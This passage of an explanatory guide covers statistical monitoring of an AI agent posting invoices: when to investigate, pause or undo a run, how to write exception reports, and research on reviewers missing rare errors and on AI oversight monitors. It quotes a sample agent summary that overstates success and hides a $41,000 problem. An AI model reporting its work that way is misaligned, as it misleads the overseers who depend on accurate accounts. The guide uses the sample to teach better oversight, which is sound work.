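| 3 | 10.7% |
| 4 | 40% |
| 5 | 78% |

Dyckman also allowed for a sound process going wrong between periods. If that happens 1% of the time, the probability after the second lot is about 23%. Without this allowance, a long series of good lots would bring the software's estimate of the chance of a later problem close to zero.

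As with a single invoice, the threshold is the cost of investigating divided by the saving from fixing the fault. That saving shrinks as the run nears its end. Suppose a faulty lot contains four more undetected errors than a sound one, at $80 each, and an investigation costs $60. After lot 7, three lots remain, so fixing a fault would save $960 and the threshold is 60/960, or 6.25%. The probability of a fault is 10.7%, so the company should investigate, even though the run is probably sound. After lot 9, only one lot remains, so fixing a fault would save $320. The threshold is then 18.75%, and the same three failures wouldn't justify a pause.

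The answer depends on the starting assumptions. If the initial chance of a fault is 1%, three failures raise it to only 2.3%, and the company should carry on after lot 7. If a faulty run has a failure rate of 4% instead of 10%, five failures raise the chance of a fault from 5% to 40% instead of 78%. A company can estimate the initial chance of a fault and the failure rate of a faulty run from earlier runs that people have checked.

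Robert Kaplan, another accounting researcher, extended the rule in the same year. Dyckman's formula assumes that a fault not investigated now will last until the end of the period, although a manager who waits can still investigate after the next result. Kaplan's version compares the total expected cost of investigating now with that of waiting, including the costs and benefits of later investigations. After lot 7, waiting for one more lot would cost $320 if the run is faulty, but it would also help show whether there is a fault. A lot without failures would cut the probability of a fault from 10.7% to 0.2%, while one with five failures would raise it to 89%.

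Kaplan found the cheapest choice with dynamic programming, which starts at the final period and works backwards. Largay reports that research on these decisions dropped abruptly after 1969 because problems of practical size were too hard to compute. A laptop can now solve a problem with ten lots and two possible states in a moment. Largay's method allowed more than two states, which would suit an agent that might have a minor fault or a serious one.

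### How much the complicated rules add

The evidence that these rules are worth the trouble is mixed. Magee (1976), in *A Simulation Analysis of Alternative Cost Variance Investigation Models*, compared six rules and a benchmark that always knew whether the process was faulty. Kaplan's rule did best, with the two-standard-deviation rule close behind. Gribbin later reran two of Magee's cases with 200 simulated years each. The figures are the average yearly cost of variances and investigations:

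| Rule | Process stays sound 70% of months | Process stays sound 90% of months |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate every overspend | $644 | $446 |
| 10% above standard | $551 | $323 |
| One standard deviation | $475 | $229 |
| Two standard deviations | $434 | $151 |
| Dyckman's rule | $415 | $161 |
| Simplified multi-period rule | $430 | $166 |
| Perfect knowledge | $407 | $127 |

Gribbin found no significant difference in cost between Kaplan's rule and the simplified multi-period rule, which uses a fixed cost limit. When faults were rare, the two-standard-deviation rule did better than both complicated rules.

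Jacobs (1978), in *Evaluation of Effectiveness of Some Cost Variance Investigation Models*, tested six models in the field. According to Gribbin's summary, none was consistently best. Models that used earlier results did somewhat better as a group than those that used only the latest one, and Dyckman's and Kaplan's rules tended to give similar results. Jacobs measured physical quantities instead of dollars, so the findings may not apply to costs.

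Gribbin also checked whether costs follow a normal distribution, as most of these rules assume. In 12 of 14 departments at one factory, weekly labour variances, measured as percentages, failed the tests of normality. In one simulation, wrongly assuming normality raised the cost of Dyckman's rule only from $378 to $383. Misjudging the standard deviation raised costs far more. In a separate numerical calculation, assuming it was $30 when it was $10 raised a manager's costs from $121 to $238.

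Magee adds that a manager's choice of rule depends on how the company judges the manager. A manager who has to meet a budget may prefer a simple rule even if a complicated one would save the company money. Similarly, a supervisor whose bonus depends on the number of invoices processed has a reason to ignore alarms.

### Failures that come in clusters

You can calculate the standard deviation of a failure count from the failure rate only if the failures are independent. Suppose invoices arrive in pairs on one scanned page, and a bad scan makes both unreadable. If 2% of the scans are bad, the average lot still has one failure. But four or more failures occur in 8.9% of lots, compared with 1.8% if the failures were independent, so the control chart gives about five times as many false alarms.

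Overdispersion, which is variation beyond what chance would produce, is common. *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’* found it among Dutch intensive care units in every year of its data and widened the limits to allow for it. The Laney p′ chart, which *Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan* describes, widens its limits by multiplying sigma by a factor based on how much neighbouring lots differ. For this month's ten lots, the factor is 1.19, which raises the limit from 3.97 failures to 4.55, so the chart would signal at five.

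Ten lots are too few to show whether that extra variation is real. Anhøj and colleagues warn that limits are less reliable with fewer than about 20 to 25 points. It is often simpler to count causes, so one bad scan counts as one failure however many invoices it affects. The log should still list every affected invoice, because each one needs attention.

### A baseline that includes the fault

Wider limits can also hide a fault if the company calculates them from the faulty run. The University of Minnesota Morris distinguishes between charts with limits calculated from the current data and charts that use a fixed standard. Suppose a fault raises the failure rate to 6% of invoices in every lot. With the fixed standard of 2%, the chart signals at four failures. If the company calculates the limits from this run, the centre line moves to 6% and the chart signals only at nine. The chart then shows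 a stable process because the failure rate is the same in every lot.

The company should therefore set the baseline from runs that people have reviewed, and change it only after somebody has explained the new failure rate. When it changes models, it should review some invoices and measure the normal rate again rather than let the chart adjust itself. Dubey calibrated a monitor on one model and used it on another, where it did little better than chance and raised an alarm in 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on the second model solved most of the problem.

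### Testing many groups at once

Averages over a lot can hide failures in one group, such as foreign-currency invoices, so the company may also want to test each supplier, currency and document type. Each test adds a chance of a false alarm. With 40 suppliers and a 5% chance for each, a sound run would produce two false alarms on average, and at least one 87% of the time.

Hospitals face the same problem, and *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* (Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues, 2023) describes a common solution with two levels, an "alert" for results outside the 5% limits and an "alarm" for those outside the 0.2% limits. If each of the 40 suppliers had a 0.2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 7.7%. On an invoice run, an alert could add a supplier to a list for the clerk to check later, while an alarm would pause that supplier's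 invoices.

The choice of method affects which groups stand out. Pavlou and colleagues applied several methods to 88 hospitals that perform a common heart procedure. The methods that allowed for overdispersion identified seven outliers in total but agreed on only two. Ignoring it added several more. A flag is therefore a good reason to check some of a supplier's invoices, but it doesn't prove that the agent handles that supplier badly.

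Small groups have the opposite problem, because they rarely produce enough failures to test. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* gives the example of a hospital with seven patients and a normal failure rate of 1.25%. The hospital would have no failures 92% of the time, and 84% of the time even if the odds of failure doubled. For a supplier with seven invoices, the company can combine several months of invoices or review all seven for $28.

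Adding rules to one chart also increases false alarms, and NCSS's *P Charts* warns that the time between them becomes very short when several pattern tests run together. The company should choose its groups and rules before the run and count the false alarms they would have caused in earlier, sound runs.

### Continue, pause, stop or undo

After an alarm, the company has four options:

| Response | What happens | When it makes sense |
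|---|---|---|
| Continue | The agent carries on and the alarm goes into the report | Errors are easy to correct and few invoices remain |
| Pause and ask | The agent finishes the current invoice and waits | A person can quickly find out whether there is a fault |
| Stop | The remaining invoices go back in the queue | The fault is real and nobody can fix it soon |
| Undo | Software reverses entries made since the fault began | Most of those entries are wrong and nobody has acted on them |

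The agent's speed affects whether there is time to ask a clerk before more invoices are posted. Suppose the agent posts ten invoices a minute and the clerk takes 20 minutes to answer a message. If the agent carries on after lot 7, it will finish the remaining 150 invoices before the clerk replies. A person who posts ten invoices an hour would post three or four in that time. Software should therefore pause a fast agent's run as soon as an alarm occurs, and then notify the clerk.

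Irreversible work justifies an earlier pause. If the agent were sending payments and each error cost $400 instead of $80, the threshold after lot 7 would fall from 6.25% to 1.25%. Two failures in that lot, which put the probability of a fault at 2.2%, would then be enough to pause the run. The company can make the work easier to reverse by having the agent save entries as drafts and having software release them after each lot passes its checks.

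A pause doesn't have to lead to a full investigation. *An evaluation of alternative cost variance investigation models* adds partial investigation as a third choice, because managers often lack time for a full one. *The value of multiple testing in cost variance investigation* (1993) shows that the best investigation generally includes more than one test. *Optimizing the Search for Cost Deviation Sources* works out the order in which to examine possible causes.

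The order in which a clerk checks possible causes can matter even when there are only two. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a new invoice layout caused the failures and a 30% chance that the scanner did. Checking the layout costs $10, and checking the scanner costs $2. Starting with the layout costs $10 + 0.4 × $2 = $10.80 on average. Starting with the scanner costs $2 + 0.7 × $10 = $9 on average, so the clerk should check the scanner first.

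Stopping may also end a run that would have succeeded. *StopLoss* (2026) trains monitors to stop coding agents that are likely to fail. It judges them by cost per retained success, which is the total cost, including monitoring, divided by the number of successful runs that the monitor didn't interrupt. By this measure, its monitors were cheaper than language-model judges in all four settings. A company could calculate the same figure for correctly posted invoices to see how much money it loses when a rule stops too many sound runs.

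Undoing work is the riskiest choice when most entries in a lot are right. Reversing all of lot 7 would remove 47 entries because of three invoices that aren't in the books. It also can't recall a payment that a bank has already sent. Undoing works better when software can identify where the trouble started. Dubey returned each flagged run to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts, then ran it again from there. This recovered 45% of the failures, compared with 16% for simply trying again, and raised overall success from 52% to 73%.

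### Pilot lots

A company can also run a pilot, in which the agent processes one lot of 50 invoices, a clerk reviews every invoice in it, and the company releases the other 450 only if the results are good. If a fault affects 10% of invoices, the pilot lot will contain at least one affected invoice 99.5% of the time.

Reviewing the pilot costs $200. Suppose again that the run has a 5% chance of being faulty, with undetected errors in 10% of invoices instead of 2%. Stopping a faulty run would prevent 36 extra errors in the remaining 450 invoices, which would cost $2,880, so the pilot saves $144 on average if the clerk recognises the fault. The clerk also corrects errors in the pilot itself, which saves about $96 and brings the total to $240, slightly more than the review costs.

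A pilot is worth much more when the agent, the instructions or the accounting program is new. With a 20% chance of a fault, stopping a faulty run saves $576 on average. If the company has run the same setup many times and estimates the chance at 1%, the total saving falls to about $112, and a smaller pilot makes more sense.

The pilot should include every kind of invoice. If the clerk picks 50 at random, there is about an 18% chance of missing all 16 foreign-currency invoices. Choosing a few of each kind avoids this, but the pilot's error rate is then a poor estimate of the whole run's, because rare types make up too much of the pilot.

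A clean pilot also can't rule out faults that develop later. In Serval's ledger test, the model mistook almost no new records for repeats until after the first 200 steps. So the company still needs to chart the lots that come after the pilot.

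## Writing the report so that exceptions are acted on

Once the company has decided which invoices a person should see, somebody still has to read about them and act. An agent left to summarise the run of 500 invoices in its own words might write:

> Invoice processing is complete! 490 of 500 invoices (98%) were posted. A few could not be processed because of data issues and may need manual review. Details are in the log.

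A clerk can't act on this without opening the log and working out which ten invoices it means and what is wrong with them. The message also counts nine unconfirmed entries as successes and gives no hint that one of the "few" is worth $41,000. A better report of the same run would look like this:

> **Totals.** All 500 invoices ($1,000,000) have a status: 481 ($928,820) are in the books and match the manifest, 9 ($18,000) are posted but unconfirmed, and 10 ($53,180) are not posted.
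>
> **Questions for the manager** (4 invoices, $47,000)

| Invoice | Amount | Expected | Found | Decision needed | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 318 | $41,000 | One supplier account | Two matching accounts, 5120 and 5127 | Which account is right? | $820 late fee on Friday |
| 228 | $2,300 | $2,000, from the purchase order | $2,300 billed | Accept or dispute the extra $300? | $46 discount lost on Friday |
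| 431 | $1,700 | Bank account on file | A different bank account | Is the change genuine? Call the number on file | Stays unpaid; $34 late fee |
| 476 | $2,000 | A new bill | Entry 88213, apparently for the same bill | Is it a duplicate? | Stays unpaid; $40 late fee if it is a new bill |

> **Failures for the clerk** (6 invoices, $6,180)

| Invoice | Amount | Expected | Found | Repair needed | If nobody acts |
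|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 342 | $90 | Readable phone bill | Unreadable scan | Get a new copy | Phones may be cut off on Monday |
| 014, 122, 236, 281 | $6,000 | Exchange rate for Swiss francs | No rate in the accounting program | Enter the rate and rerun all four | $120 in late fees; later invoices in francs also fail |
| 307 | $90 | Readable stationery bill | Unreadable scan | Get a new copy | $2 late fee |

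> **Status unknown** (9 invoices, $18,000). The accounting program accepted invoices 487 to 495, but the checking software can't find the entries yet. The software will look again at 6 p.m. Do not post them again. Tomorrow the clerk will check any that are still missing.
>
> **Checks on the 490 invoices marked done.** Software compared 481 with the manifest by amount and supplier. A clerk checked every field of a random 60 and found no errors, so up to 22 of the 490 could still be wrong (95% confidence). Nobody has checked due dates, tax or expense categories on the other 430.
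>
> The attached file lists all 500 invoices with their statuses and entry numbers.

Software should fill in the totals, IDs, amounts and statuses from its log, and the agent can describe what it found on each document.

### Order, defaults and unknown items

The report separates questions from failures because different people deal with them. A clerk can enter an exchange rate without asking anyone, while disputing $300 with a supplier takes some authority. If both were in one list, the manager would have to read about bad scans, and the clerk might wait for permission to fix them.

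Each table lists the invoices from highest to lowest expected loss, which is the cost of ignoring an invoice multiplied by the chance of that cost. In the order the agent processed them, the $41,000 invoice would be seventh of ten. Sorting by amount would put the phone bill near the bottom. But if there is a 25% chance that the phone company cuts off service, and that would cost $1,000, ignoring the bill costs $250 on average, more than the $120 in late fees on the four Swiss invoices. The suspected duplicate is last among the questions because there is only, say, a 10% chance that it is a new bill, so ignoring it costs about $4 on average.

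The last column also gives the default. Invoice 431, with the changed bank account, stays unpaid until somebody calls the supplier, so if the manager forgets about it, the company loses $34. If the default were to pay, the company could lose the full $1,700. People also need to know the effect of a decision before they make it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files. In 31 of them, users faced approval prompts that showed a command without explaining what it would do to their files.

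The report doesn't include the agent's guess at the right supplier account. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. The manager can ask for the guess after looking at the two accounts.

The nine unconfirmed invoices get their own line because they are neither successes nor failures. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people who checked an agent's web research wanted the same distinction, between information the agent couldn't find and information that contradicted the request.

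### When a group hides a failure

The report lists the four Swiss invoices on one line because one repair should fix them all. If they were on separate lines, the clerk would have to diagnose the same problem four times. But a group is also a small summary, and it can hide a failure just as "47 of 50 done" can.

If the report had grouped the two unreadable scans as "2 unreadable invoices, $180", the phone bill would have been hidden in the least urgent line. Both invoices need the same repair, but ignoring the phone bill costs far more. The report should therefore list an item separately if its own expected loss would put it much higher on the list than its group.

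A clerk can also close a group too early. Suppose invoice 236 has a second problem, such as a supplier who isn't in the books. The clerk enters the exchange rate, reruns the four invoices, sees entries appear and marks the group resolved, although only three invoices have posted. Software should keep the group open until every ID in it has a final status that needs no more work.

Amounts within a group can also cancel out, like the two labour variances at Jerry's Ice Cream. If one supplier charges $300 too much and another $300 too little, the line should show $600 in price differences instead of a net of zero.

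### How often people miss rare problems

Accounting researchers studied how people handle exceptions decades ago, for example in *Human Information-Processing For Decisions To Investigate Cost Variances* (Brown, 1981). Psychologists have since run many experiments on the related problem of finding something that is rarely there.

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search images somewhat like those that airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the experiment with 20 people, who looked for a tool among pictures of toys, clothes, birds and food. Half of them could press a key to correct their previous answer:

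| Images with a tool | Missed, no correction allowed | Missed, correction allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Many of the misses were evidently slips by people who had got used to pressing the key for "no tool" and pressed it before they could stop themselves. Reviewers of an exception report should therefore be able to reopen an item easily, at least until the payment goes out.

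Slips don't explain every miss. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attribute the misses mainly to mind wandering, in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) describe a consistent pattern in which people can still tell rare targets from other objects but need more evidence before they report one. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

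These figures can't be applied directly to invoices. Fleck and Mitroff's participants took less than three seconds per image on average, while a clerk may spend several minutes on an exception. Fleck and Mitroff also cite a large study that found no significant effect of rarity on the accuracy of radiologists, who usually take 30 to 90 seconds per scan. Other studies have found the effect in radiologists, so extra time may reduce the problem without removing it.

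An exception list also makes errors more common among the items a person reads. In the earlier calibration example, a clerk who reads all 1,000 invoices is looking for 49 errors, or about one in 20. If software reports only the 100 most suspicious invoices, 32 of them are wrong, or about one in three. A short list therefore saves reading time and may also make each error easier to catch.

The reverse is true when the company lowers its threshold. Suppose it reports the next 200 invoices too, which contain 10 errors. If the clerk still caught 80% of all errors, the extra reviews would find 8 more. But if the lower error rate made the clerk less alert and the share caught fell to 70%, the number of errors caught would rise only from 25.6 to 29.4. The company would then pay $800 for 200 more reviews and avoid about $300 in losses.

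### How people review the work of AI agents

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that people who use an imperfect aid miss problems it fails to flag and follow its wrong advice. Experts do this too, and training and instructions haven't prevented it.

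Both findings matter for an exception list. A clerk who follows the list is supposed to ignore the invoices that aren't on it, so checking the list more carefully won't reveal errors in the rest. The clerk may also follow wrong advice about invoices that are on the list, which is another reason to leave out the agent's recommendation.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail. In the last two, it contained an error that the checks missed, although the instructions had explained that the checks covered only basic functions.

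People fixed the hidden error in only 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did more than run the required check, but their extra checks often couldn't have revealed the error. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Running the supplied example again didn't reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would have.

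People in this experiment readily noticed the visible failures, which resemble exceptions on a list. The hidden errors are more like mistakes in invoices marked done. A clerk who rechecks only the arithmetic on a sampled invoice won't discover a wrong due date, so the report should state which fields nobody has checked.

A better layout alone may not improve decisions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three small studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the second, people recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks also differed, so the comparison is rough. Several people who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's process had looked reasonable. This supports telling the reader what was expected and what was found instead of narrating what the agent did.

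The third study compared an improved checklist with the agent's ordinary log. Accuracy was similar, at 77% with the checklist and 73% with the log. But when people accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it with the checklist, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 with the log. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green check marks may have contributed, because the checklist marked a requirement as met whenever the agent had logged it as met, even if the agent was wrong. An exception report could also make people more confident in wrong results if its totals came from the agent.

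These tests are also fairly artificial. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises research on AI oversight for relying mostly on theory or on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. People who check a stranger's museum prices for an hour may behave differently from a clerk who will have to explain a missed payment.

### Losing touch with normal work

One objection to reporting by exception is that people who see only problems forget what normal work looks like and start to approve whatever they receive. Industry analyst Fern Halper raises this concern in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, with the example of call centres where AI agents take the routine calls and pass the difficult ones to people. Junior staff no longer get the routine practice that would teach them to handle the difficult calls.

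Some evidence from medicine suggests that doctors lose skill after they start using AI. Gan and Gan describe a study of colonoscopies at several centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In procedures without the AI, the share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so differences in patients or effort could explain part of the fall.

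Gan and Gan also use a mathematical model to show how a better automatic checker can leave an organisation less prepared for the day it fails. In their example, improving the checker raises the share of errors detected from 86.8% to 99.3% while it works. The organisation then stops paying for routine practice, because people's skills add little. When the checker first fails, the organisation's staff catch 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% in the organisation with the weaker checker. These figures come from a model, but an accounts department that relies on good software could easily stop paying for practice too.

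The evidence of approval by habit is more direct. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents, made over seven months by 400 repeat reviewers. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of reviews to the last. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period in the same projects, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient overall. However, the agents' code may have improved, and the study didn't measure its quality directly.

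Users also get used to permission prompts. In a test of 16 people for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 read the prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to make them go away. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that users gave up reviewing the information because of time pressure, fatigue or overload, so repeated approval may not be a sign of trust.

One response is to give reviewers ordinary invoices too. Some professions already require regular practice. According to Gan and Gan, US reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter to keep their active status, and airline pilots must have made three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days. In a study of 126 airline pilots, recent practice was a better predictor than total experience of how well they flew a manual approach. A clerk could similarly process 20 ordinary invoices a month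 without seeing the agent's entries.

However, the company shouldn't mix those ordinary invoices into the exception list. If it added 300 correct invoices to the list of 100 that contains 32 errors, the share of wrong invoices would fall from 32% to 8%, and the clerk might miss more of them. Separate practice and the monthly random sample both show the clerk normal work without making errors rarer on the list. Adding minor problems to the list probably wouldn't help either. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* found that adding less important targets was not a good way to stop people missing rare ones.

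Another option is to plant known errors and see whether reviewers find them. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and telling screeners afterwards that the weapons weren't real. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. They had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of ordinary trials. The students found the T more often when the researchers added 50 trials with feedback, whether in a block halfway through or spread throughout, and false alarms remained rare.

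The benefit was mostly limited to the kind of target the researchers planted. When students searched for both Ts and Os, planting more of one letter mainly helped them find that letter. A company that plants only wrong amounts may therefore make its clerks better at finding wrong amounts but no better at noticing a changed bank account.

The wider evidence for planted errors is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases didn't improve detection over having two people read each scan.

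Planting errors in invoices is a good way to measure how well reviewers catch them. If a clerk finds 16 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate is that the clerk catches 80% of such errors, although the true figure could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. The company can use this estimate when setting its reporting threshold. The test also needs correct invoices, since a clerk who rejects everything would find all 20 errors. Software must keep the planted invoices out of the real books and make sure nobody pays them.

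Yu and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers and having a second person check long runs of approvals, but they didn't test either measure. Surprises may keep people alert only briefly. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This is weak evidence because the second group had only six people, but it is a reason to spread planted errors over the month.

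### Measuring whether the report works

The most basic measure is the share of exceptions that people resolve by their deadline. An exception is resolved when the books or the supplier's record show the outcome, not when somebody clicks "reviewed". The company should calculate the share by value as well as by number. If the manager and clerk resolve everything except the $41,000 invoice, they have resolved 9 of 10 exceptions but only 23% of the total value ($12,180 of $53,180).

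The calculation has to include every exception the software raised. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that each week Anthropic's monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 records of its agents' internal work. Other software filters and summarises these flags, and people review about 50. Even if people resolved all 50, we would know little about the rest.

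Time to resolve is more informative when it is split into stages, and Pistillo and colleagues divide it into the time from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to the fix. In one incident at OpenAI, the monitoring software raised a flag within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but it took another 2.5 hours to stop the run. On an invoice run, a long wait before anyone opens an exception may mean that nobody is responsible for it. A long wait after someone opens it may mean that the report left out something the reader needed, or that the reader had no authority to decide. The company should also track the oldest open exception, because a low average can hide one that everybody avoids.

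Neither measure covers errors that never reached the list. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording whether people discover each defect during review, after review or once the work is in use. An accounts department could record whether it learned of each error from the exception list, the random sample or a supplier's complaint. Suppliers rarely complain about overpayments, so the random sample is the fairest measure of errors the list missed.

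The company should read these figures together. If raising the threshold halves the list, people will probably resolve a larger share of exceptions, and faster, even if the extra errors that get through cost more than the review time saved.
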